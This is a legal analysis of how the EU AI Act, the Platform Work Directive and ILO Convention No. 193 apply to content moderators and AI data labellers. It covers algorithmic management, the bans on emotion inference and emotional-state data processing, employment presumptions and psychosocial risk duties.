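Software assigns and scores the work of many content moderators. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will give these moderators some rights concerning that software, mostly from December 2027. The Act contains no rule on the working conditions of data workers, who review harmful material so that AI systems can learn to recognise it or refuse to produce it.

Like the Digital Services Act, the AI Act binds companies directly. Its main duty-holders are providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use the systems in their work. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months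 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the dates that matter for moderators and data workers, as given in that regulation and in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work, Article 5(1)(f) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
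| Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems used to manage workers | 2 December 2027 |

### Which management software is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 4 covers employment, and includes AI systems intended to:

- make decisions on the terms of a working relationship, on promotion or on dismissal
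- allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or personal traits
- monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour.

The Act's rules for AI systems apply to software at a moderation site only if that software counts as AI. Under the Act's definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output. The recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A spreadsheet can calculate a utilisation rate or a basic accuracy score, so the Act would probably not cover the metrics behind much of the pressure that moderators describe.

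The same problem affects other workplaces. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports on an OECD survey and notes that most such management tools are not AI.

An AI system that rates individual moderators would be high-risk even if a manager made every final decision. Its provider could not rely on the exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare a manager's decision. That exception does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work.

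The table applies the rules to tools that an outsourcing company might use at a hypothetical site in Lisbon.

| Tool | High-risk under Annex III? | Does the emotion ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard that counts decisions and compares them with a benchmark | Probably not, because it is not AI | No |
| Queue that sends each post to the next free moderator | No | No |
| Model that learns who handles violent videos fastest and sends them more | Yes | No |
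| Model that predicts falling accuracy and recommends warnings | Yes | No |
| Webcam software that infers distress from faces | Only if an exception to the ban applies | Yes, in most cases |
| AI that searches chat messages for signs of distress | Probably | Probably not |

Older tools may be exempt from the high-risk rules. Article 111(2) sets a grace period for systems that were on the market before the rules start to apply, which lasts unless their design changes significantly. The 2026 recitals extend this to further copies of the same type and model. An outsourcing company could therefore install an old scoring system in 2028 "without any additional obligations". The grace period covers operators, a term that includes deployers, so the Act would apparently not even require the company to tell its moderators about the system. But moderation software changes often, and a significant design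 change would end the exemption.

### Information and human oversight

Article 26(7) requires an employer that deploys a high-risk system at the workplace to tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand "that they will be subject to the use" of the system. It does not require the employer to negotiate or ask for their agreement. At the Lisbon site, the company would have to announce the model that predicts falling accuracy, but could introduce it over the moderators' objections.

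Other laws may require more than the EU AI Act. The Act leaves existing duties to inform and consult workers intact, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*. These include the Framework Directive's duty to consult, which applies whether or not the new technology is AI.

Outsourcing may create a gap, because paragraph 7 binds only "deployers who are employers". An outsourcing company is both a deployer and an employer if its managers use the platform's scoring system to decide who gets a warning. But if only the platform's staff see the scores, and they ask the outsourcing company to take people off the project, the platform could argue that it is not the moderators' employer, and the outsourcing company could argue that it does not use the system. A court might reject the outsourcing company's argument if the company acts on the scores, but the Act does not settle the point.

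Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and "necessary support" to do it, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. At the Lisbon site, a team leader should be able to overrule a low accuracy score after finding that the benchmark was wrong. Oversight is less useful when the problem is the target, because the team leader has no error to correct if the system accurately reports that a moderator reviewed 130 videos in an hour against a target of 150.

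The requirement to support the people who carry out oversight does not apply to moderators who check decisions made by moderation AI, because software that removes social media posts is not on the high-risk list.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of that provision of the Act, deployers must inform workers, ensure human oversight, follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, report risks and keep its logs for at least six months. Pape writes that the Act requires only the first two of employers, which is slightly incomplete.

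The logs could help in an injury claim if they show how the system assigned violent videos. But the moderator in the Barcelona case asked for recognition of his illness 15 months after he went on leave. A company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them by then.

None of these duties requires an outsourcing company to assess how a scoring system affects moderators' health. The Act does require fundamental rights assessments from some deployers, mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about customers. Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable health risks that they can reduce through design or technical information. A lawyer could argue that a live ranking of moderators poses such a risk because it discourages breaks. The 2026 recitals suggest a narrower reading, since they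 describe the requirements as addressing risks "inherent to AI systems", such as bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. A provider is more likely to test whether its system underrates Portuguese speakers than whether it discourages breaks.

The Act's AI literacy rule, which is already in force, may give moderators some training. Providers and deployers must support the AI skills of their staff and of others who operate AI on their behalf, which would include outsourced moderators using a platform's AI tools. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of skill. The rule does not require training in how to cope with traumatic material.

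### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban already applies, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the duty to inform workers, the ban applies regardless of who employs them, so a platform could not avoid it by having a contractor employ the moderators.

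An employer might want to use such a system to protect moderators. The software could watch their faces for signs of distress and pause the queue or alert a counsellor. The employer could argue that the exception covers this because secondary traumatic stress is a health risk.

Most versions of that argument fail under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025. The guidelines define the exception narrowly, and it does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. They list AI intended to detect burnout or depression in the workplace as an example of a system that remains prohibited. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a company could still try to defend a system with a specific medical purpose. A certified medical device that a clinician uses to treat a particular moderator would be much easier to defend than cameras that monitor all moderators at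 their desks.

This strict approach is justified at a moderation site. The Barcelona court found that having to hide emotions contributed to the risk in the moderator's job. A camera used to detect distress could make moderators hide it more carefully, especially if they suspected that they might lose their job over a bad reading. Moderators in Africa already believed that counsellors passed information to managers. An employer can still offer confidential questionnaires and health checks, and can reduce the number of violent videos moderators see without knowing how anyone feels.

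The Commission interprets the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice or typing patterns. On this reading, software that infers distress from the words in a chat message is not banned. The text of Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, so a moderator could argue for a wider interpretation, but the Act's definition of emotion recognition and its recitals support the Commission.

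Fatigue is also outside the ban, because the recitals treat it as a physical state, not an emotion. An employer could use AI to detect tired eyes, subject to the high-risk rules and data protection law. The emotion ban does not regulate whether the employer then gives the moderator a break or records a drop in performance.

### People who review material to train AI

Data workers will get the same rights as moderators under Article 26 if they have an employer in the EU and an AI system scores their work. The Act adds no protections relating to the content they see, although several of its rules depend on their work.

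The data governance rules in Article 10 come closest to addressing labelling work. Providers of high-risk systems that train models with data must manage how they prepare it, including annotation and labelling. The rules aim to make the data suitable and to find biases that could harm people affected by the finished system. A provider can comply with Article 10 if descriptions of sexual abuse are labelled accurately, even if the work harms the labeller.

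Article 10 also leaves out most chatbots, because general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must cover where the data came from and how the provider cleaned and filtered it, but providers do not have to record who did the filtering or what support they had. Providers of the most powerful models must also do adversarial testing, in which people or software try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but the Act sets no conditions for the testers.

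The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter expects companies not to retaliate against staff who report a model's systemic risks to the authorities. This might protect a data worker who has evidence that a model could help build a weapon, but the code does not cover pay, pace of work or exposure to disturbing material.

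The bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 could create more of this work. A provider may not sell an AI system that foreseeably generates child sexual abuse material unless it has reasonable safeguards. The recitals of the European Union's amending regulation mention data cleaning, refusal training, content classification and filtering as possible safeguards, and allow lawful testing of whether a system complies. Software can do much of this, for example through hash matching, but a person may have to check material when the software is uncertain. The recital on safeguards describes what they should achieve for victims but does not mention protecting the people who apply them.

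### China, the United States and Italy

China regulates data labelling more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear labelling rules, check samples for accuracy, supervise labellers' work and give them training that raises their awareness of the law. These rules aim to make the output better and more politically acceptable.

Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, providers should test labellers before they start and allow "sufficient and reasonable" time for each labelling task. This is one of the few AI rules that address the pace of data work. A labeller with an impossible quota could cite it, but it does not specify a number of seconds or items, and its purpose is to make data secure and accurate. It does not include counselling or an exposure limit. National standards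 with further rules on labelling took effect in November 2025.

The United States has no general federal AI law. In September 2023, Democratic lawmakers led by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal wrote to nine companies about the pay and conditions of the data workers behind their AI systems, but the letter gave those workers no legal rights. The No Robot Bosses Act, introduced in the Senate the same year, dealt with workers managed by software. It would have barred employers from relying only on automated systems for employment decisions and required trained human oversight. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

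California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if they work for the developer and are responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents. A contractor's labeller who reports unbearable working conditions would not qualify.

Italy's AI law of September 2025 explicitly mentions workers' health. Employers who use AI must use it to improve working conditions and protect workers' "psychophysical integrity", and must inform workers about its use. Moderators in Italy could cite this if a scoring system exhausted them. But the principle is broad and concerns workers on whom AI is used, so it fits less well for a labeller harmed by material they review for a future model.

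### Room for stronger rules

Italy can legislate on AI at work because of Article 2(11) of the AI Act. EU countries normally may not add stricter requirements to a regulation that harmonises rules for the single market, but Article 2(11) allows them, and the EU itself, to keep or introduce laws that better protect workers when employers use AI. It also allows collective agreements that are more favourable to workers.

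Spain already gives a broader right to information than the AI Act will. Since 2021, Spanish works councils have been entitled to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions. The right covers simple algorithms as well as AI, so it could include the formula behind a moderator's accuracy score. A union could also negotiate an agreement that forbids automatic warnings or sets a maximum pace of work.

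Article 2(11) permits such rules but does not require any country to adopt them. On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament voted 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for new EU-wide rules on algorithmic management, according to the Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). These rules would apply whether or not a tool counts as AI.

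The committee that drafted the text wanted to ban employers from processing data on workers' emotional, psychological or neurological states, according to SCL's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*. That would cover the chat messages that the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition probably misses. But legislators would have to word the rule carefully, or it could also hinder the confidential questionnaires that help employers find out which queues are making people ill.

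Before the final vote, the centre-right European People's Party had the word "legislative" removed from Parliament's request, so Parliament asked the Commission only for a "proposal", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a 'proposal'*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reported that this ambiguity was unlikely to end a deadlock within the Commission over binding rules.

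The Commission answered on 10 March 2026. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) reports that the Commission repeated its general commitment to respond to such resolutions with a legislative act, but made this subject to consulting unions and employers. It wanted to focus on enforcing existing protections and add targeted measures only where necessary, without duplicating the AI Act or data protection law. A parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak".

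By July the Commission was consulting on rules to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring, as part of the planned Quality Jobs Act. Austria's minister welcomed a European framework, while Belgium, Sweden and Estonia spoke against new initiatives, according to Agence Europe's *Quality jobs member states split on need for a new initiative*. In a statement published by IndustriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation argued that non-legislative measures would not be enough.

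Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) wrote on 30 November in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that Commission Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the proposal would be adopted in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Parliament and national governments would still have to agree to it before it could bind any employer.

The two labour law scholars want employers to assess a management system's health risks before introducing it and throughout its use, and to suspend harmful systems. They would keep employers responsible for software supplied by others and also hold the vendors accountable. This could help where a platform supplies the review tool, because the contractor could no longer blame the platform and the platform might have its own duties as the vendor. The wording would determine whether a platform that supplies a tool to its own contractor counts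 as a vendor.

### Whether AI law should cover working conditions

One argument for leaving working conditions to labour law is that the same content can harm workers in the same way, whatever their reason for viewing it. A beheading video can harm both a moderator who removes it from a social network and a labeller who tags it for an AI model. An exposure limit in AI law would protect only the labeller, while the Framework Directive covers both if they are employees in the EU. Labour inspectors also know how to examine rotas and sickness records, whereas the authorities that enforce the AI Act mainly deal with products.

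This argument is convincing for the content that employees in the EU see, but weaker for the software that manages them. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. They cite research by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, linking algorithmic performance monitoring to greater strain and exhaustion. The Framework Directive places a general duty on employers to deal with those risks, but an inspector who cannot find out how a system sets the pace of work will struggle to enforce it. Rules on algorithmic management could provide that information, and they would work as well in a labour law as in an AI law. The EU's directive on platform work already contains some of these rules, but only for digital labour platforms.

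Labour law offers less protection to data workers outside the EU. A labeller in Nairobi cannot rely on the Framework Directive against a Kenyan contractor or an American AI company. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act, by contrast, applies to any company that places AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever it is established. Legislators could use that scope to require decent conditions for the people who prepare the training data.

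The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their model consumed, or an estimate, even though this does not affect how safely the model answers a question. Legislators could also require them to document how many people reviewed harmful material, which contractors employed them and any exposure limits. Supporters of the current rules might object that the Act regulates AI and not how companies produce it, but the energy requirement is already an exception.

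Like the Digital Services Act's reports on moderators, documentation alone would not oblige anyone to provide support. It would also be less visible than those reports, because providers give it to the authorities on request and do not have to publish it. A binding minimum standard would do more for a labeller in Nairobi, but regulators in Brussels would need a way to check compliance in an office where they have no inspectors.

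## Laws on digital labour platforms: the EU directive and ILO Convention No. 193

A self-employed person who reviews images through a task website has no employer, so the Framework Directive obliges nobody to assess the risks of that work. Two recent laws cover work that software organises, including some done by people without an employer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, is a treaty that binds only countries that ratify it.

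Neither law mentions content moderation. Both apply to a "digital labour platform", a term whose definition probably excludes most moderators because they work for outsourcing companies or directly for social networks.

### What counts as a digital labour platform

Under Article 2 of the directive, a business is a digital labour platform if it provides a service that meets four conditions:

1. The business provides the service at least partly at a distance, by electronic means such as a website or an app.
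2. It does so at the request of someone who receives the service.
3. The service involves organising individuals' paid work, online or in person, as "a necessary and essential component".
4. The business uses automated systems to monitor the work, or to take or support decisions that significantly affect the workers.

Most moderation companies would meet the fourth condition. It covers any electronic system that supports supervising or evaluating work, so a dashboard that counts decisions per hour is enough, even though it is probably not AI.

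The third condition is the hardest for moderators. According to the recitals, organising work means at least playing a significant role in matching demand for a service with a person who has a contract with the platform or an intermediary and is available for a specific task. A website that only displays adverts does not organise work. The recitals also exclude companies that organise volunteers, and services in which the work is only a minor, ancillary part.

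Convention No. 193 has a similar definition, but it also covers businesses that only facilitate work, and it does not require the work to be an essential part of the service. It is narrower in that it requires automated decision-making, so software that only counts a moderator's decisions would not be enough. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues from the record of the negotiations that the definition still excludes plain noticeboards and job boards. De Stefano, a labour law scholar, assisted the workers' representatives in those negotiations.

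### Three workers

The table gives the most likely answer for three people who might review the same video.

| Worker | Platform Work Directive | Convention No. 193, in a country that has ratified it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of an outsourcing company in Lisbon | Probably not covered, but arguable | Probably not covered, but arguable |
| Self-employed reviewer in Lisbon who uses a task website | Covered, but without the safety duties | Covered, including prevention of harm |
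| Moderator employed directly by a social network | Very probably not covered | Very probably not covered |

The outsourced employee in Lisbon would have a weak argument that the social network is a digital labour platform because no large network could operate without moderation. In the directive's examples, transport and cleaning, the customer asks for the work itself. People use a social network to post and watch videos, and moderation supports that service.

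The employee has a better argument that the outsourcing company is a digital labour platform. The company provides moderation online at the network's request. The service consists almost entirely of individuals' paid work, and software monitors that work. Read literally, the directive's four conditions cover this arrangement. A queue that sends each reported post to the next free moderator arguably also matches demand with a person available for a specific task.

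The outsourcing company would reply that, by the same reasoning, most call centres would be digital labour platforms. The recitals describe these platforms as "a distinct form" of organising services, different from more traditional ones, and employing salaried staff on eight-hour shifts is traditional. A court would probably agree with the company. But the directive applies whatever kind of contract the worker has, so paying staff a salary does not by itself take the company outside it.

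Even if the employee won, the duties would fall on the outsourcing company. To make the network responsible for them, the employee would have to show that the network is the digital labour platform and the outsourcing company its intermediary. One recital slightly supports this argument, because under it a platform may be the recipient of the service it organises. On this argument, the network would be organising moderation for its own use through a contractor.

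The Convention's broader wording gives the employee a slightly better case, provided the software makes decisions, such as who receives which post. The Convention also leaves more to national legislators, who could name outsourced moderation when they implement it.

Self-employed reviewers are the clearest case. The directive's recitals describe websites for small online tasks, such as tagging, as a type of digital labour platform. Ceretelli (2026) classes Amazon Mechanical Turk and Clickworker as this type. Silberman (2023), in *The Definition of ‘Digital Labour Platform’ in the Proposed Platform Work Directive*, tested an earlier draft of the definition and found that it roughly fitted such sites, where a client makes a request, a worker responds and the client pays. It fitted YouTube poorly, because people usually make videos there without a request.

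Some websites are harder to classify. EU-OSHA interviewed a reviewer who used two sites, one that matched applicants with clients and another where clients negotiated the task and pay directly with applicants. The second site looks more like a noticeboard, but the reviewer needed a good rating on both, which suggests that both influenced who got the work.

The directive covers work done in the EU, wherever the website is based, so it protects a reviewer in Lisbon who uses an American site but not one in Manila who reviews images for a Portuguese client. The reviewer in Manila could benefit from the Convention if the Philippines ratified it. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the Convention addresses.

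To argue that the directive applies, a moderator employed directly by a social network would have to rely on the recital about platforms that are their own customers. If that recital covered ordinary employees, a warehouse that managed its staff by software could also be a digital labour platform. The European Parliament would then have had much less reason to ask in December 2025 for rules on algorithmic management in all workplaces. A moderator employed by a separate subsidiary has a slightly better argument, because the recital also mentions services for another company in the same group. No court appears to have decided any of these questions for moderators.

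### The presumption of employment

Task websites usually classify their reviewers as self-employed. Article 5 of the directive makes that classification easier to challenge. If the facts indicate that the company running the website directs and controls the reviewer, the law must presume that the reviewer is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Each country determines which facts count under its own law and practice, taking account of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, because the directive doesn't list them.

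A moderator could point to the way many platforms manage their workers. According to EU-OSHA, platforms record speed, accuracy and rejected tasks, log keystrokes and take screenshots, then offer work to the people with the highest scores. The company running the platform could answer that its moderators choose their own hours, decline tasks and work for competitors.

Some evidence could support either side. One site told EU-OSHA that it lets workers accept only one task at a time and temporarily blocks them after a certain number of tasks, so that nobody treats the work as a full-time job. A reviewer could describe these limits as control over working time, while the site could say they show that nobody depends on the work for a living.

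A digital labour platform holds most of the evidence about whether a moderator is an employee, so the EU directive requires that national courts be able to order the platform to disclose what is relevant, including confidential information. A labour authority that suspects misclassification must act without waiting for the moderator to sue.

A reviewer who wins employee status gains rights under the Platform Work Directive and also comes under the Framework Directive. The employer must then assess the risks that the images themselves pose.

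But the presumption does not automatically apply in social security cases, such as the one in which the Barcelona moderator won recognition of his illness. A self-employed reviewer with the same illness could rely on the presumption in such a case only if national law extended it. Otherwise, the reviewer might first have to prove employment in a labour court, and the social security system might not accept the result. The presumption also has no effect on work done before 2 December 2026.

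### Intermediaries

Article 3 covers people who work for a digital labour platform through an intermediary, a business that has a contract with both the platform and the worker or stands between them in a chain of subcontractors. Member states must ensure that these workers have the same protection under the directive as those who deal with the platform directly. "Where appropriate", this must include joint and several liability, which lets a worker claim the full amount owed from either company.

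*Article 3 in the platform work directive on intermediaries* calls Article 3 "possibly the most ambiguous provision in the Directive" and predicts that its effects will differ widely between countries. It argues that, at the very least, the presumption of employment and the rules on algorithms should cover workers in subcontracting chains.

If the definition covered moderators, a strong version of Article 3 would help them, because a social network often sets their targets while a contractor employs them. As it is, the article mainly helps reviewers who work on a task website through a small agency.

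According to Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026), the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, suggested a more radical solution that would require food delivery platforms to employ their workers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support such a ban on subcontracted labour. A similar rule for content moderation would make Meta or TikTok the employer of all its moderators.

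The Commission must review the directive by December 2029, paying particular attention to intermediaries. It could use that review to clarify whether the directive covers outsourced moderation.

### The ban on processing data about emotional state

Article 7 of the EU directive prohibits digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a person's "emotional or psychological state". The ban protects self-employed people as well as employees, and it applies from the start of recruitment.

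This ban goes further than the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, which the Commission limits to biometric data. Under the directive, a task website may not scan a reviewer's messages for signs of distress. It also may not process any private conversations, including those between reviewers, or use personal data to infer someone's state of health.

The directive makes no exception for medical or safety purposes. Suppose a website asks reviewers to complete the CORE-10 distress questionnaire every month, and its software stops sending violent images to anyone who scores 25 or more. Although this is meant to protect reviewers, Article 7 forbids it because the system would process data on their psychological state to allocate work. The reviewers' consent would not help, since the recitals say platforms should not rely on it because of the imbalance of power.

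The website could still cap the number of violent images for all reviewers. It could also survey them anonymously to find out which tasks cause distress, since truly anonymous answers are not personal data.

On balance, the strict rule suits task websites, where a reviewer who admitted to distress might receive less work and never learn why. But it also prevents a site from automatically giving extra protection to the people who most need it. Data protection authorities enforce this article and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

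### Psychosocial risks and undue pressure

Article 12 contains the directive's main safety duties. A digital labour platform must evaluate the risks of its automated systems, including psychosocial risks, assess whether existing safeguards are suitable, and introduce preventive measures. It must also consult workers or their representatives. According to the recitals, the platform should make its evaluation available to them and to the authorities.

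The article also prohibits platforms from using these systems in a way that puts "undue pressure on platform workers" or endangers their physical or mental health. The directive does not define undue pressure or set a maximum pace, so an inspector would again have no number to enforce. But the recitals describe the kind of pressure meant, including software that speeds up work and removes the gaps between tasks. A live ranking that withholds work from the slowest tenth of reviewers could well count as undue pressure.

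The duty covers risks from the automated systems but does not clearly extend to risks from the content itself. Suppose a platform's software sends one reviewer 300 violent images a day because that person handles them quickly. The platform must assess this risk, because the software creates the concentration of violent material. If a client uploads 300 violent images and the reviewer picks them from an open list, the harm comes mainly from the images, and an employed reviewer would have to rely on the Framework Directive for protection.

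Low pay per task raises a similar problem. EU-OSHA describes a Mechanical Turk task that paid 10 US cents for watching and categorising a video, with instructions encouraging workers to speed up playback. At that rate, a reviewer has to finish 65 videos an hour, one every 55 seconds, to earn $6.50. The platform has to consider this pressure if its software sets the price, but if the client sets it, the platform can argue that no automated system was involved.

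Self-employed reviewers do not benefit from Article 12 because its safety duties cover only "platform workers". *'Not the usual gig'* (Countouris and De Stefano, 2025) examines the directive's two categories of people. A "platform worker" has an employment relationship, or a court or authority has found that one exists. A "person performing platform work" is anyone who does the work, including the genuinely self-employed.

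| Duty of the digital labour platform | Owed to employees | Owed to the genuinely self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Not to process data on emotional state (Article 7) | Yes | Yes |
| To explain which automated systems it uses and how they work (Article 9) | Yes | Yes |
| To have a person decide on suspending or closing an account (Article 10) | Yes | Yes |
| To explain and review automated decisions (Article 11) | Yes | Yes, with an exception for some business users |
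| To assess psychosocial risks and avoid undue pressure (Article 12) | Yes | No |
| To consult workers' representatives on new systems (Article 13) | Yes | No |

The exception in Article 11 probably does not affect most reviewers. It concerns people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online marketplace, whereas a reviewer's client is normally a company.

The omission of self-employed people from Article 12 is more serious. EU-OSHA concluded that content review carries the greatest risks when task websites organise it. The reviewer it interviewed had also moderated for a traditional company, which had a safety policy and trained counsellors. The websites offered little beyond an occasional reminder to take a break. The one article that deals with these reviewers' health therefore excludes them unless they can show that they are really employees.

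A self-employed reviewer still has the other rights. If a site closes the reviewer's account because of a low accuracy score, a person must have made the decision, and the site must give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. The reviewer can ask the site to reconsider, and the site must reply in writing within two weeks. These rights protect the reviewer's income and may reduce the stress of unpredictable software, but they do not limit how many violent images the reviewer sees.

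### The position after 2 December 2026

Haász (2026), citing EUobserver, reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania, and found that about half of the other countries were debating bills.

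Portugal was not among the four, although it had added its own presumption of employment for platform work to its Labour Code in 2023. A reviewer in Lisbon therefore had to rely on Portuguese law as it stood when the deadline passed.

A directive binds governments, not companies, so an employed moderator in a country that has not implemented Article 12 cannot sue a digital labour platform simply for breaching that article. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a person who suffers loss because the state has not implemented the directive on time may be able to claim compensation from the state. Both routes are slower and less certain than a claim under a clear national law.

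On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Its usual next step is a letter of formal notice, which gives a government two months to reply. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reported that it sent such letters in September over missed deadlines for other directives. If a country still does not act, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines.

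Laws that are passed late may also be weak. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, Stawiska (2026) reported union warnings that some governments planned to weaken existing labour laws. Under the directive, countries may not use it as a reason to lower the protection that platform workers already have. They may go further than it requires, for example by extending the safety duties to self-employed reviewers.

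### Prevention under Convention No. 193

The International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Governments, employers and workers all vote at the conference, so the result shows broad support, though a vote in favour does not commit a government to ratify.

Article 4 requires each ratifying country to take appropriate measures to prevent accidents, diseases and other injuries to the health of digital platform workers, including those who are self-employed. The country must specify what public authorities, platforms and workers each have to do, taking account of workers' employment status and the need to assess risks.

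For self-employed image reviewers, the most important difference from the EU directive is that an EU country that ratified the Convention would have to give them some protection against work-related illness. Article 12 of the directive does not require this. De Stefano argues that a country may adapt the measures to self-employed people but may not exclude them from protection altogether.

That reading follows the text, but countries still have a lot of freedom because the Convention does not specify which measures are appropriate for psychological harm. A country could require websites to label violent tasks, limit exposure and pay for counselling, or it could give them little more than a duty to provide information and leave the rest to the reviewers.

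A separate Recommendation, a non-binding text that often accompanies an ILO convention, was supposed to give more detailed guidance. Negotiators ran out of time to finish it, according to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the solidarity economy.

### Could a video be an "imminent and serious danger"?

Article 5 gives platform workers the right to leave a work situation if they have reasonable justification to believe that it presents "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health". They must inform the platform without delay, and are protected from "undue consequences". De Stefano's examples are a courier in severe weather, an exhausted driver and an online worker who faces harmful content without protection.

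The wording is more favourable to reviewers than the similar right in the Framework Directive, which also requires the danger to be unavoidable. A reviewer would only have to show good reason to believe that a video would cause illness. A disorder such as PTSD is clearly serious, and although the Convention does not define health, the ILO's general safety convention, No. 155 of 1981, includes mental elements in its definition.

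The word "imminent" is difficult to apply, as it is in the Framework Directive. The right is easiest to defend when a reviewer who has had panic attacks after watching beheadings opens a task that shows another one. A panic attack could come within minutes, and the past attacks give the reviewer a reasonable basis for expecting it.

The worker who opened a photo-tagging job and found stills from Islamic State videos would have a less certain case. After seeing the first still, the worker could guess what the next ones would show. They would likely cause great distress, but a government or court might not accept that this is a serious danger to health. A healthy reviewer who refuses to spend the coming month on violent images has the weakest claim under Article 5. The prevention duty in Article 4 is better suited to gradual harm.

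Websites could object, with some reason, that reviewers could refuse the job they had agreed to do if every disturbing image counted as a danger. The simplest answer is to let reviewers skip any item without proving danger, as EU-OSHA recommends for moderators in general. National law could require this under Article 4 and keep Article 5 for emergencies.

The ban on undue consequences would matter most on platforms that rank their workers. If a moderator leaves a task, software may mark them as unreliable and offer them less work. De Stefano argues that the right excludes such penalties, including automated ones. The word "undue" probably allows a platform to withhold payment for the unfinished part of a task, but lowering the moderator's rank would be much harder to justify.

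Reporting could also be difficult because, according to EU-OSHA, some platform workers can reach the company only through a chatbot or a website. A reviewer having a panic attack needs a single button that stops the task and notifies the site.

### Automated systems, intermediaries and exclusions

Articles 13 to 15 deal with software that manages workers:

- **Article 13** requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or make decisions about their work. Platforms must also explain how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work.
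- **Article 14** requires countries to ensure that platforms use such systems responsibly, consistently with fundamental rights at work.
- **Article 15** gives workers a written explanation, on request, of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. It also provides for a review, "as appropriate", if an automated decision leaves them unpaid, suspends their account or ends their work.

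Article 14 could help with workload, because the fundamental rights include a safe and healthy working environment. A union could argue that a ranking system that penalises moderators for short breaks between violent videos is not a responsible use of software. The argument would be more direct under the EU directive, which expressly mentions psychosocial risks and undue pressure.

The Convention's rules on decisions are also weaker than the EU's. It requires "appropriate human involvement" but does not say that a person must decide whether to close an account, and it sets no deadline for a reply. Both laws give a right to an explanation only for decisions in which software plays a part, so neither gives a reviewer that right when a client rejects their work by hand. In a survey that EU-OSHA cites, almost 90 percent of people who did small online tasks reported having work rejected.

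Under Article 24(3), a country that permits intermediaries must determine which responsibilities belong to the platform and which to the intermediary. If the Convention covered an outsourced moderator, a good national law could make the social network responsible for the pace its software sets, and the outsourcing company responsible for breaks and counselling. But the article does not require joint liability, and a country could give nearly all the duties to the intermediary and still comply, provided the Convention's protections worked in practice.

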